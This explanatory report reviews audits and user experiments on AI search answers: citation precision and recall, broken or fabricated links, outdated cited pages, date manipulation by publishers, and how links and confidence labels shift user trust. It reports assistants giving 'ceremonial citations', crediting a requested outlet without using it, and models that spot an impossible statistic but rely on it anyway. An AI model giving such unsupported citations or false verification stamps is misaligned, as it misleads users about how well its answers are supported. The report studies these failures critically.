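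A label could also include the model's track record. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, describes a test in which models answer factual questions on 41 subjects without looking anything up, and graders count correct answers, errors and refusals to guess. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more correct answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, and made slightly more errors, so it must have declined less often. Results for a single subject would be more useful to a permit applicant than an overall score. If a model had answered 60 percent of questions about official fees correctly, that figure would be a better guide to whether to trust "180 euros" than any cutoff date. The figure would need regular updating, since accuracy on current fees falls as the model ages.

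When a fact was rare in the model's training data, declining to answer may be better than labelling the answer. Davidson and colleagues consider declining the desired behaviour in small models, which cannot store everything their users ask about. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, already refused most questions about thinly covered facts, but it was less cautious when asked to confirm them. Such a model might refuse to answer "What does the permit cost?" but say yes to "It's still 180 euros, right?" The second question calls for at least as much caution as the first.

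## Audits of the sources and dates AI search relies on

An assistant with a search tool can open the ministry's fee page before it answers, so it can cite the page and give the retrieval date. How much this helps the user depends on whether the link works, the page supports the sentence that cites it, and the page is current. Auditors have measured the first two repeatedly since early 2025. There is less evidence on whether cited pages are current, and some of it relies on dates that publishers can set as they like.

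### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well an answer's citations support its sentences. **Citation recall** is the share of factual sentences supported by their cited sources. **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany. In an invented example, an assistant answers the permit question in four sentences with five citations.

| Sentence | Source attached | Does it support the sentence? |
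|---|---|---|
| The permit costs 180 euros. | Ministry's fee page | Yes |
| | Newspaper article | Yes |
| Processing takes six weeks. | Ministry's fee page | No |
| | Forum post | Yes |
| Applicants must come in person. | Ministry's page of opening hours | No |
| Students pay half. | None | – |

Two of the four sentences have a supporting source, so recall is 50 percent. Three of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 60 percent.

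An assistant can easily improve one measure while worsening the other. If it kept only the two links after the first sentence, precision would rise to 100 percent and recall would fall to 25 percent. If it added ten links to every sentence, recall would probably rise, but the user would have to open many useless pages to find the right one. Neither measure shows whether a sentence is true or current. The forum post supports the six weeks even if its author was guessing, and the first sentence keeps its perfect score even if both pages are two years out of date.

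Inferred claims are harder to score. If the 180 euros is the sum of charges on two pages, the pages support the figure only together. A strict grader would count the sentence as supported when measuring recall, but would count neither link as supporting it when measuring precision.

The large audits of news answers grade whole answers rather than single claims, and one badly sourced claim can be enough for an answer to fail. This makes their failure rates look high next to rates for single claims. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with a citation that has a 92 percent chance of being relevant, the same as a Wikidata reference. If the errors are independent, 57 percent of such answers will contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

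### Eight search engines and 1,600 excerpts

In February 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search engines could identify the source of a passage. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review that March, covers eight tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and a test version of Grok 3. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, publication date and web address. They used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results.

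The test measured whether each tool found the right article, publisher and URL. It did not cover publication dates, so it doesn't show how well the tools report them.

Together the tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37 percent for Perplexity and 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Grok 3's 200 answers included 154 citations that led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's answers had a fabricated or broken link. The subscription versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free versions, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined less often.

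Some tools found the right article but linked to the wrong page. Perplexity Pro sometimes linked to copies on other websites, and Grok 2 tended to link to the publisher's home page. Either kind of link would make a verification stamp unreliable, because a copy may show the date the second site posted it, and the home page may drop the story by the next day.

Blocked access explains part of the failure. Publishers can ask AI companies not to use crawlers (programs that collect web pages) on their sites, and a tool that respects the request should decline to answer. But 10 of the 20 publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, and Gemini still gave only one completely correct answer. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, although no publisher blocked it.

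The test shows that AI search tools could not be relied on to provide a working link in early 2025. The 60 percent figure isn't an estimate of how often citations in ordinary answers are wrong, because people rarely paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. Columbia Journalism Review also warns that the same prompts would probably produce different outputs a second time.

### 2,709 news answers in 14 languages

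In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, examined how AI assistants answer ordinary news questions. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, when the default models were GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini.

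Journalists graded 2,709 answers on five criteria: whether the answer was accurate, including in the wording of quotations; whether the sources provided supported its claims; whether it separated opinion from fact; whether it added a slant that its source lacked; and whether it gave enough context for a reader who didn't know the subject. On each criterion, they rated the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

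| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant sourcing issue drops from 31 to 18 percent. Of Gemini's answers, 42 percent had no link to a specific page, and 54 percent made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to check. One answer repeatedly credited CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, although none of its five links led there. The questions may have encouraged this, because each began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) suggests that Gemini credited the requested source without using it. Users who don't name a preferred source may therefore see the problem less often. The graders were also judging how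 AI companies treated the graders' own employers, which want more control over how their material is used.

Citations often made the other assistants' answers look better supported than they were. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three of them. One of the other six was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak.

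Outdated information was among the most common accuracy problems, although the study gives no rate for it. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope in answers to at least one broadcaster. Francis had died on 21 April, and Copilot's answer included that date. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. A grader who ignored dates would count that as a good citation, because the article supports the sentence. Showing the year next to the claim would have let readers spot the error.

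Questions with fast-changing answers had the most problems. 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Yle's journalists noticed that assistants combined articles from different stages of a story as if they described the same moment. An answer like that needs a date for each figure, because a single date would hide that the figures come from different times.

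The BBC had run a similar study in December 2024, so 362 BBC answers from that round can be roughly compared with 237 from the second. The share with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the number without a direct link fell from 25 to one. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing issues fell from 27 to 10 percent, while Gemini's stayed at about 47. Accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 percent, which could be chance in samples of this size. The BBC had switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants, so the comparison may understate the progress.

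### Audits from 2026

Newer audits focus more on whether a source deserves to be cited. They use different questions and grading rules, so a higher failure rate in 2026 than in 2025 doesn't mean assistants got worse.

The largest audit is Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, for which experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots. About 90 percent of the answers about the US midterm elections had a material flaw, which could be a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation to an outlet controlled by a foreign state. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error. More than half of all election answers must therefore have been flawed only in their partisan lean or choice of sources, and people will disagree about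 those judgements more than about facts.

The best source for American voters is their state's election website, as the ministry is for the permit applicant. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* began with 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in September and October 2025, and a second round in the winter brought the total to nearly 1,000. States United reports that the results improved, but the two services still directed voters to the official state site less than half the time. Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the study, Google's service began replacing written summaries with lists of links, which shows that an audit of a search product can become outdated within weeks.

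NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, studied how often chatbots cite political sites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes the results, which appeared in September. NewsGuard's analysts collected 168 answers from seven chatbots to election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2 percent of the answers. The rate was 70.8 percent for ChatGPT, 54.2 each for Copilot and Perplexity, 50 for Claude, 41.7 for Gemini, 37.5 for Meta AI and 29.2 for Grok. These percentages suggest 24 answers per chatbot, which is too few to rank them reliably.

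Only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan. Even if the links were genuine and the pages supported the sentences, a reader who saw "The Alaska Independent" as a source wouldn't learn that a political organisation was behind it. A stamp with the site's name and today's date wouldn't tell them either. The questions were about these particular sites, so voters' own questions may lead to them less often. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

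In August 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published results from five months of tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. Its reporters asked the models about a false claim shortly before publishing an article that debunked it, then again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors but did not report how many questions they asked, so an error rate can't be calculated.

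Some of these errors resembled false stamps. ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow matched footage of a building in Tel Aviv. It named an Israeli outlet as the first to post the video, on 26 October 2024, but both the source and the date were wrong. A Gemini model said that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Those citations could score well on precision, because the articles may well say what the model claimed.

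In the second round of questions, once the fact-check was online, every model that had mistaken a fake photograph of an aircraft window for a real one corrected itself. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's articles to correct an error about an AI-generated picture of Earth, but two other Gemini models repeated it. Many of the first-round mistakes were therefore made when there was no good page to find, and a model could have reported that it had found no reliable source.

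Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and to prompts that linked to social media posts instead of supplying the images. The results may therefore be worse than what people see in the apps.

### Spotting a false statistic and using it anyway

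An assistant that combines several pages must decide how much weight to give each one. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. One source disagreed with the rest and backed its figure with a plausible method and some statistics.

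In some versions the statistics were impossible. One source claimed a 95 percent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. For a share of 75 percent, the standard formula gives a width of

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The claimed interval was nearly 60 times too narrow.

The researchers measured the lone source's influence as (*ŷ* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*), where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the lone source's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources' figures. A value of 0 means the estimate matched that average, and 1 means it matched the lone source. In one case, the majority put retention at about 82 percent and the lone source put it at 49 percent. Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning, then estimated 52 to 55 percent, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

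| Influence of the lone source | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |

When the researchers showed the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models named the exact problem with the narrow interval in 95 to 100 percent of cases. They were much worse at spotting an impossibly small p-value in a marketing example, which the best model caught 23 percent of the time. All six models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed. They could find a particular flaw when told to look for flaws, but they could not reliably tell good statistics from bad.

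Instructions to check the numbers helped unevenly. The most detailed prompt, which listed the exact tests that would expose the false statistics, cut the influence of impossible statistics on Sonnet 4.5 from 0.64 to 0.19, but it also cut the influence of valid ones from 0.72 to 0.42. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism. That seems too strong for GPT-5.4, where the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26 and that of valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. Still, a developer can't write such a list without knowing in advance what will be wrong with the source.

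*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes a similar gap in systems that forecast events from news articles. Claude Sonnet 5 and three faster, cheaper "flash" models judged 975 passages one at a time. They flagged 98 percent of the fabricated articles but also 46 percent of the genuine passages, so a system that discarded every flagged passage would lose nearly half its good evidence. If one passage in five is fabricated, only about 35 percent of the flagged passages will be fabricated. When the forecasting systems received the fabricated article along with the others, they based their forecasts on it. One system had a supervising model that detected the problem, but that model's forecast replaced the average of the other forecasts in only 10 of 300 runs.

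If an assistant copies an impossible statistic from a report and checks it against that report, its verification stamp is accurate even though the statistic is impossible.

### How old the cited pages are

In January 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues reported in *Navigating the Shift* that AI search cited newer pages than Google did for shopping questions, although users might expect older ones because the models learned from old text. They ran 100 queries about consumer electronics and 100 about cars, most of them requests to rank products, through Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Perplexity Sonar Pro and Google. They collected up to ten web addresses per query from each.

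Their software checked four places for a page's date: descriptive tags in the page's code, structured data fields for publication and modification dates, tags that mark a time, and the visible text. If it found several dates, it chose the publication date over the modification date. If it found none, it treated the page as undated. The page's age was the number of days between its date and the day the software collected the page.

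| | Electronics: median age | Electronics: undated | Cars: median age | Cars: undated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 7% | 148 days | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 7% | 162 days | 27% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 37% | 217 days | 57% |
| Google | 130 days | 38% | 493 days | 56% |

The software found no date for about a third of the pages across both subjects (2,093 of 6,108), and the medians leave these pages out. The 493-day median for Google's car pages is especially uncertain because more than half of those pages had no date, so the median for all of them could be far higher or lower. The electronics figures for Claude and GPT-4o are much more reliable.

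The preference for publication dates also affects the ages. If a publisher wrote a car insurance guide in 2021 and thoroughly revised it last week, the software counted it as years old when both dates were present, but as a week old when only the revision date was. The team did not check whether newer pages gave better answers. A recent page is an obvious advantage for "best smartphones" but not for how long to boil an egg.

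For verification stamps, the missing dates matter more than the medians, because an assistant that promised a publication date with every source would have had to omit or guess the date for about one page in three.

### An invented date changes the ranking

Before a search assistant answers, a model often sorts the pages it has found and passes on only the best. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a date alone could affect this sorting. They used 129 search queries from two public test collections and seven models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen 2.5. The procedure had four steps:

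1. A keyword search found 100 passages for each query.
2. The model sorted them by relevance.
3. The researchers put an invented publication date in front of each passage. The lowest-ranked passage got 1 January 2025, the next one up got 1 January 2024, and so on to 1 January 1926 for the passage at the top.
4. The model sorted the dated passages again.

The list would have stayed in the same order if dates had no effect on the model's ranking, and it would have reversed if the model had ranked by date alone.

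All seven models moved passages with newer dates into the top ten, raising the average date there by between 0.8 years (the larger Qwen model, on one of the two collections) and 4.8 years (the smaller Llama model, on the other). Each place in the original list corresponds to one year, so replacing the passage in tenth place with the one in 58th would raise the average by 4.8 years. The average date in the bottom ten became older with every model. The largest move by a single passage was 95 places.

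These figures probably overstate the effect of the dates. The top ten started with the oldest dates on the list, so even a random reshuffling would have brought newer passages into it. Fang and colleagues compared dated lists with undated ones. Giving every passage the same date would have shown how much the order changes merely because text was added.

A second experiment used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. A model chose one passage from each pair, then chose again after the researchers dated its first choice 1980 and the other passage 2025. The smaller Llama model switched to the other passage in 25 percent of pairs and the larger one in 21 percent. The smaller Qwen model switched in 12 percent and the larger one in 9 percent. Some of these switches may be due to instability rather than the dates, but the larger model in each family switched less often,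 which suggests that more capable models are harder to sway. Newer models might do better still, though these results don't show whether they would.

Preferring recent passages is often sensible. If two pages give different permit fees, the newer one is better evidence, provided its date is correct.

### Why publishers change dates and leave the text alone

Search engines have long favoured pages that look recently updated. Fang and colleagues cite research on web pages in which most updates were minor, but even a minor update can reset the "last updated" date. If a search engine or an AI model uses that date and can't detect how much of the text is new, a publisher can get the same ranking advantage by changing one comma as by paying someone to research the page again, which costs more.

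The incentive also affects publishers who prefer to be honest. If a competitor resets its dates every month, an accurate page from last year drops in the rankings until its owner resets its date too. As more assistants use dates to choose their sources, resetting them becomes more profitable and the dates become less informative.

Suppose the ministry's page gives the new permit fee of 210 euros and the date 1 July 2026. A visa agency's website still lists 180 euros, but its software, like the health webmasters' script of 2001, prints the current date as the date of the last update. On 10 July an assistant finds both pages. The agency's page appears nine days newer, so a model that relies on the dates will answer 180 euros.

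If the assistant builds its stamp from the page's date, the user reads "180 euros, source updated 10 July 2026". The stamp accurately reports the date on the page, but it makes an outdated fee look current. Without a date, a cautious user might have checked the ministry's page before paying, but the stamp removes the reason to check. Experiments would be needed to test how people react to such dates.

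An NHS review that finds nothing to correct leaves a new date on unchanged text, and so does changing the date without checking the page. Neither software nor readers can tell which happened unless the publisher records who did the review and what they compared the page with.

An assistant's software can still provide dates that the publisher doesn't control. It can record when it retrieved a page and, if it keeps hashes of passages, the date since which the text hasn't changed. A more careful label for the agency's page might be "180 euros, according to a visa agency; the agency dates the page 10 July 2026, but this passage hasn't changed since at least 3 February 2025".

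## Experiments on how source links and labels change trust

The visa agency's stamp, "180 euros, source updated 10 July 2026", does harm only if the user relies on it. A user might instead open the link, or not notice the date at all. Several teams have tested how people react to source links and confidence labels on AI answers, and their results give some idea of how users would respond to a verification stamp.

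### More trust and calibrated trust

Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions about official fees and gets 100 of them right. Without links, users accept 70 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. When the same answers come with links, users accept 80 and 50 percent. They now trust the assistant more, but they are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A simple measure of calibrated trust is the gap

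*G* = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong),

which is 30 points in both cases. If the links had led people to open the pages and find mistakes, acceptance might have moved to 80 and 20 percent instead, for a gap of 60 points.

More trust can lead to better decisions even when the gap between how often users accept right and wrong answers stays the same. A decision is good if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. In this example, where half the answers are right, users make 130 good decisions out of 200 with or without links. If the assistant is right 90 percent of the time, the same acceptance rates give 69 percent good decisions without links and 77 percent with them, because most of the extra answers users accept are right. However, users also accept five wrong answers in every hundred instead of four, which is acceptable for opening hours but perhaps not for drug doses.

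Many experiments ask people to rate their trust on a scale instead of recording which answers they accept. Ratings are easy to collect, but people whose ratings rise from 7 to 8 may not act any differently. Whatever the measure, researchers can't tell whether trust is calibrated unless they know which answers were right. Two experiments from March 2024 on valid and invalid links have this limitation.

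### Links to the wrong pages

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people type ten questions of their own into a website. ChatGPT answered each one, and the software cut the answer to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five links with every answer, depending on their group, then rated their trust from 1 to 10. Each link appeared as a number, and its web address showed only when a participant moved the mouse over it.

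Some participants saw valid links, meaning the top results when the software searched Google for the text of the answer. The others saw random links, taken from earlier participants' questions. Even the valid links were not the source of the answer, because ChatGPT had written it before the search.

Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without links, 8.10 with one link and 8.17 with five. The difference between one link and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that links added 0.39 points, but that random links scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. By these estimates, random links would still score slightly higher than no links, by about 0.13 points. The team reports that links raised trust even when they were random, but its only direct comparison was between answers without links (7.73) and answers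 whose random links participants had checked (7.55), and the difference was not significant.

The lower rating for random links is hard to explain, because participants could discover that a link was random only by hovering over it. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with links, or 9.8 percent. If the drop came only from checked answers, their ratings would have had to fall by about 2.7 points to lower the average by 0.27. Checked answers with random links scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with links. Participants also did not lose trust in later answers after checking a random link.

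Much of the difference between valid and random links may be chance, because only 87 people saw random links and 110 saw valid ones. The researchers also analysed each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. The same problem affects their main result, that links raised trust, though a larger experiment also found this effect.

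Participants who checked links gave lower trust ratings, but checking may not be the cause, because participants chose when to check. People who already doubt an answer are more likely to look at its links, and a strange answer can cause both the doubt and the check. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to assign it at random. The study also counted hovering over a link as a check, so very few of the 193 checks may have involved reading a page.

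Li and Aral (2025) ran the larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They recruited 4,927 adults to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read previously collected answers from Google's AI search to the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable links, and another of 814 saw the same text without links. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the average of these ratings gave a trust score from 1 to 7.

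Links raised the score by 0.091 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If links had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 3 percent of the time, according to a test in which Li and Aral reshuffled participants among the groups.

Seven of the nine questions also had a version of the answer with one bad link. The link was broken in five of these answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the links group saw the bad version for three of the seven questions. Trust was only 0.021 points lower for answers with a bad link, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

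Li and Aral left the remaining two questions out of this comparison because Google's answers to them already contained errors. The answer on how governments fight inflation included spending increases and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and it linked to an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in this answer too.

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether people penalise bad links. One reason could be that Li and Aral changed one link per answer and left the others intact, while every link in Ding's random condition was random. But a bad link can only put off people who look at it, and few people in either experiment seem to have looked closely. In Li and Aral's experiment, links added a third of a click and six seconds per answer, so even if all the extra clicks were on links, participants opened only about one link for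 every three answers. Ding's penalty for random links is also hard to explain by what participants saw, so Li and Aral's result is probably the better guide.

Both experiments suggest that links raise trust a little even when hardly anyone opens them. The news audits found that real assistants often supply broken or irrelevant links, so some of this added trust is undeserved. Readers would probably also trust a false stamp more if it came with a plausible link.

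### Links beside right and wrong answers

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 Americans eight factual questions in August 2024. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta before giving their own. The researchers made half of Theta's answers wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web.

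The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

| Format | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without links or explanations, people agreed more with Theta's wrong answers than with its right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, a combined improvement of 16 points. Explanations raised agreement with both.

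This is good evidence that links can help calibrate trust, but the conditions were favourable, since all the links were real and relevant and the pages tended to be accurate. Even so, participants who saw links without an explanation agreed with more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

One reason is that most participants, 189 of 308, never opened a link. Another 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37 percent of the time if they opened a link, 24 percent if they had links but didn't open any, and 19.5 percent if they had no links. People chose whether to click, as they chose whether to check in Ding's experiment, so those who clicked may simply have been more careful. This doesn't bias the comparison between answers with and without links, because Kim and colleagues decided at random which answers had them.

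Links alone produced the largest gap, but they aren't always the best format. Let *p* be the share of answers that the assistant gets right. At the rates in the table, people finish with the right answer in 73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*) percent of cases when they see links alone, and in 79.9*p* + 23.1(1 − *p*) percent when they see links and an explanation. Adding the explanation therefore leads to more right answers when *p* is above 0.57. For an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, people would finish with the right answer in 69 percent of cases with links alone and 74 percent with links and an explanation, provided they treat its answers as they treated Theta's.

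In written comments, 29 participants said they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources, and one called the absence of links a red flag. If an assistant stamps only changeable or high-stakes claims, users might likewise start to doubt unstamped facts, such as the boiling point of water, unless the assistant explains why some claims don't need a stamp.

Contradictions within an answer were also a useful warning. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with these three explanations 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for the other wrong ones. Because there were only three, the difference may partly reflect the particular questions.

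### Confidence labels

An assistant can also show how confident it is in an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues studied confidence labels in 2025 through interviews, a survey and an experiment, and published *When Should I Trust This?* in October 2026.

In one interview study, eight AI users aged 16 to 29 saw designs with labels such as "high confidence" and "85%". They wanted to know how confident the assistant was, but they disagreed about what a figure like 85% meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

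One interviewee thought a very confident assistant had already checked its answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". For this user, an honest confidence label would have the same effect as a false verification stamp. A real stamp can reduce this confusion by naming the source and describing the check, but only if people read past the reassuring first word.

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 39 said they never verified the answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 said they sometimes did. The most common ways of verifying were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources that the AI provided. Asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common.

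People seem to check sources less in experiments than these answers suggest. Ding's participants hovered over links for a tenth of the AI answers that had them, and Kim's opened links for about a quarter. Exaggeration may not explain the whole difference, because "sometimes" covers a wide range and participants who won't act on an answer, for example by paying for a permit, have little reason to check it. But readers of health websites also overlooked signs of quality that they said they valued.

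In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a conversation with a chatbot. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong plant advice, for example, was to water it every day. The answer had one of six designs:

- no label
- a small label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a speech bubble
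- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- source icons
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree"

Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | Before participants learned the truth | Afterwards |
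|---|---|---|
| Trust: right or wrong answer | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Trust: small confidence label or percentage | 0.13 | No significant effect of design |
| Trust: source icons or percentage | 0.16 | No significant effect of design |
| Overall impression: right or wrong answer | 0.12 | 2.40 |
| Overall impression: source icons or percentage | 0.18 | No significant effect of design |

Before people learned which answers were right, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and the design of the label made little difference. The choice among the six designs accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in trust that other factors left unexplained. After people learned which answers were right, their responses depended almost entirely on whether the answer had been right.

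Warren and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more to people than labels do. This is true once people know how accurate an answer was, but users of a real assistant usually have to decide whether to trust it before they know. The permit applicant, for example, finds out at the counter, after paying. The small differences in the first column are therefore the relevant ones for advice.

The high- and low-confidence labels in this experiment were unrelated to whether an answer was right, but they still affected how accurate people thought it was. People rated answers with high-confidence labels 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and answers with low-confidence labels 3.62. The same participants rated right answers 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the labels changed ratings as much as correctness did.

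Among participants who saw a confidence label, trust fell by 1.42 points when the answer turned out to be wrong but rose by only 0.45 when it turned out to be right. Averaged across right and wrong answers, trust fell more after a high-confidence label (0.57) than after a low-confidence one (0.41). A user who notices a false verification stamp might well react the same way and then ignore the true ones too.

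Participants saw only a static picture with source icons, so they couldn't open any sources. The experiment therefore shows how people perceive sources, but not whether sources help them check claims.

Li and Aral tested a label closer to a verification stamp. One group saw statements highlighted in green if Google had probably found similar content, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by an average of 0.157 points compared with plain answers. Among the highlighted answers, those with only orange scored 0.338 points lower than those with both colours. If participants saw each version about half the time, answers with both colours scored about as well as plain ones, and nearly all the loss came from the orange-only version.

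Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the stated confidence is high or low, but these figures don't fit that conclusion well. No participant saw green highlights alone, so the experiment can't show how marking only supported statements would affect trust.

They also labeled some answers with an invented percentage of users who had found the information helpful. Answers with a low percentage scored 0.213 points below answers with a high one, a difference more than twice as large as the effect of adding links. The answer text was the same in every group, so people had no good reason to trust one version more than another.

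### What helps people check

If most people won't open a link, an assistant can show them the relevant part of the source instead. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three kinds of help. Participants judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, and on average 30 percent of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, a second had the three paragraphs whose words best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation that another AI had written to justify the answer.

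People made judgements faster with the excerpts, and about as accurately as with the full article. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more of the AI's answers and missed more errors. Early results suggest that this problem is worse for complex answers.

Irons and colleagues told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, which put its explanations at a disadvantage. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and they kept those objections in the test. An AI told to look for errors might have been more helpful. But many assistants write explanations to support their own answers, so the result applies to a common design.

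Because the software picked paragraphs that resembled the AI's answer, the excerpts may leave out a paragraph that contradicts it. For example, an excerpt with only the 180-euro line would miss a footnote that limits the fee to students. Irons and colleagues think that sending people to the full text may be more accurate for complicated questions.

Several of Warren's interviewees also asked for excerpts, because an excerpt shows which part of the answer came from the source. They preferred source details that unfold beneath the answer over ones that open in a separate pop-up window. For the permit, such a stamp might read "180 euros, checked on 10 January 2025" and unfold to show the line from the ministry's fee table.

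Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools for half an hour each on tasks from their own work. Checking bare links was laborious because the tools rarely indicated where in a source a claim appeared. One researcher searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing until they removed the word "theory". Others failed because the tool had paraphrased the source, so they had no exact words to search for. Two followed links to missing or outdated pages, and one received invented references.

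Even these researchers, who check sources as part of their work, often put off checking. Six planned to verify the information only when they needed it for a paper, a thesis or a dataset. Waiting may make sense for a researcher who will return to the claim months later, but the permit applicant has to pay this week.

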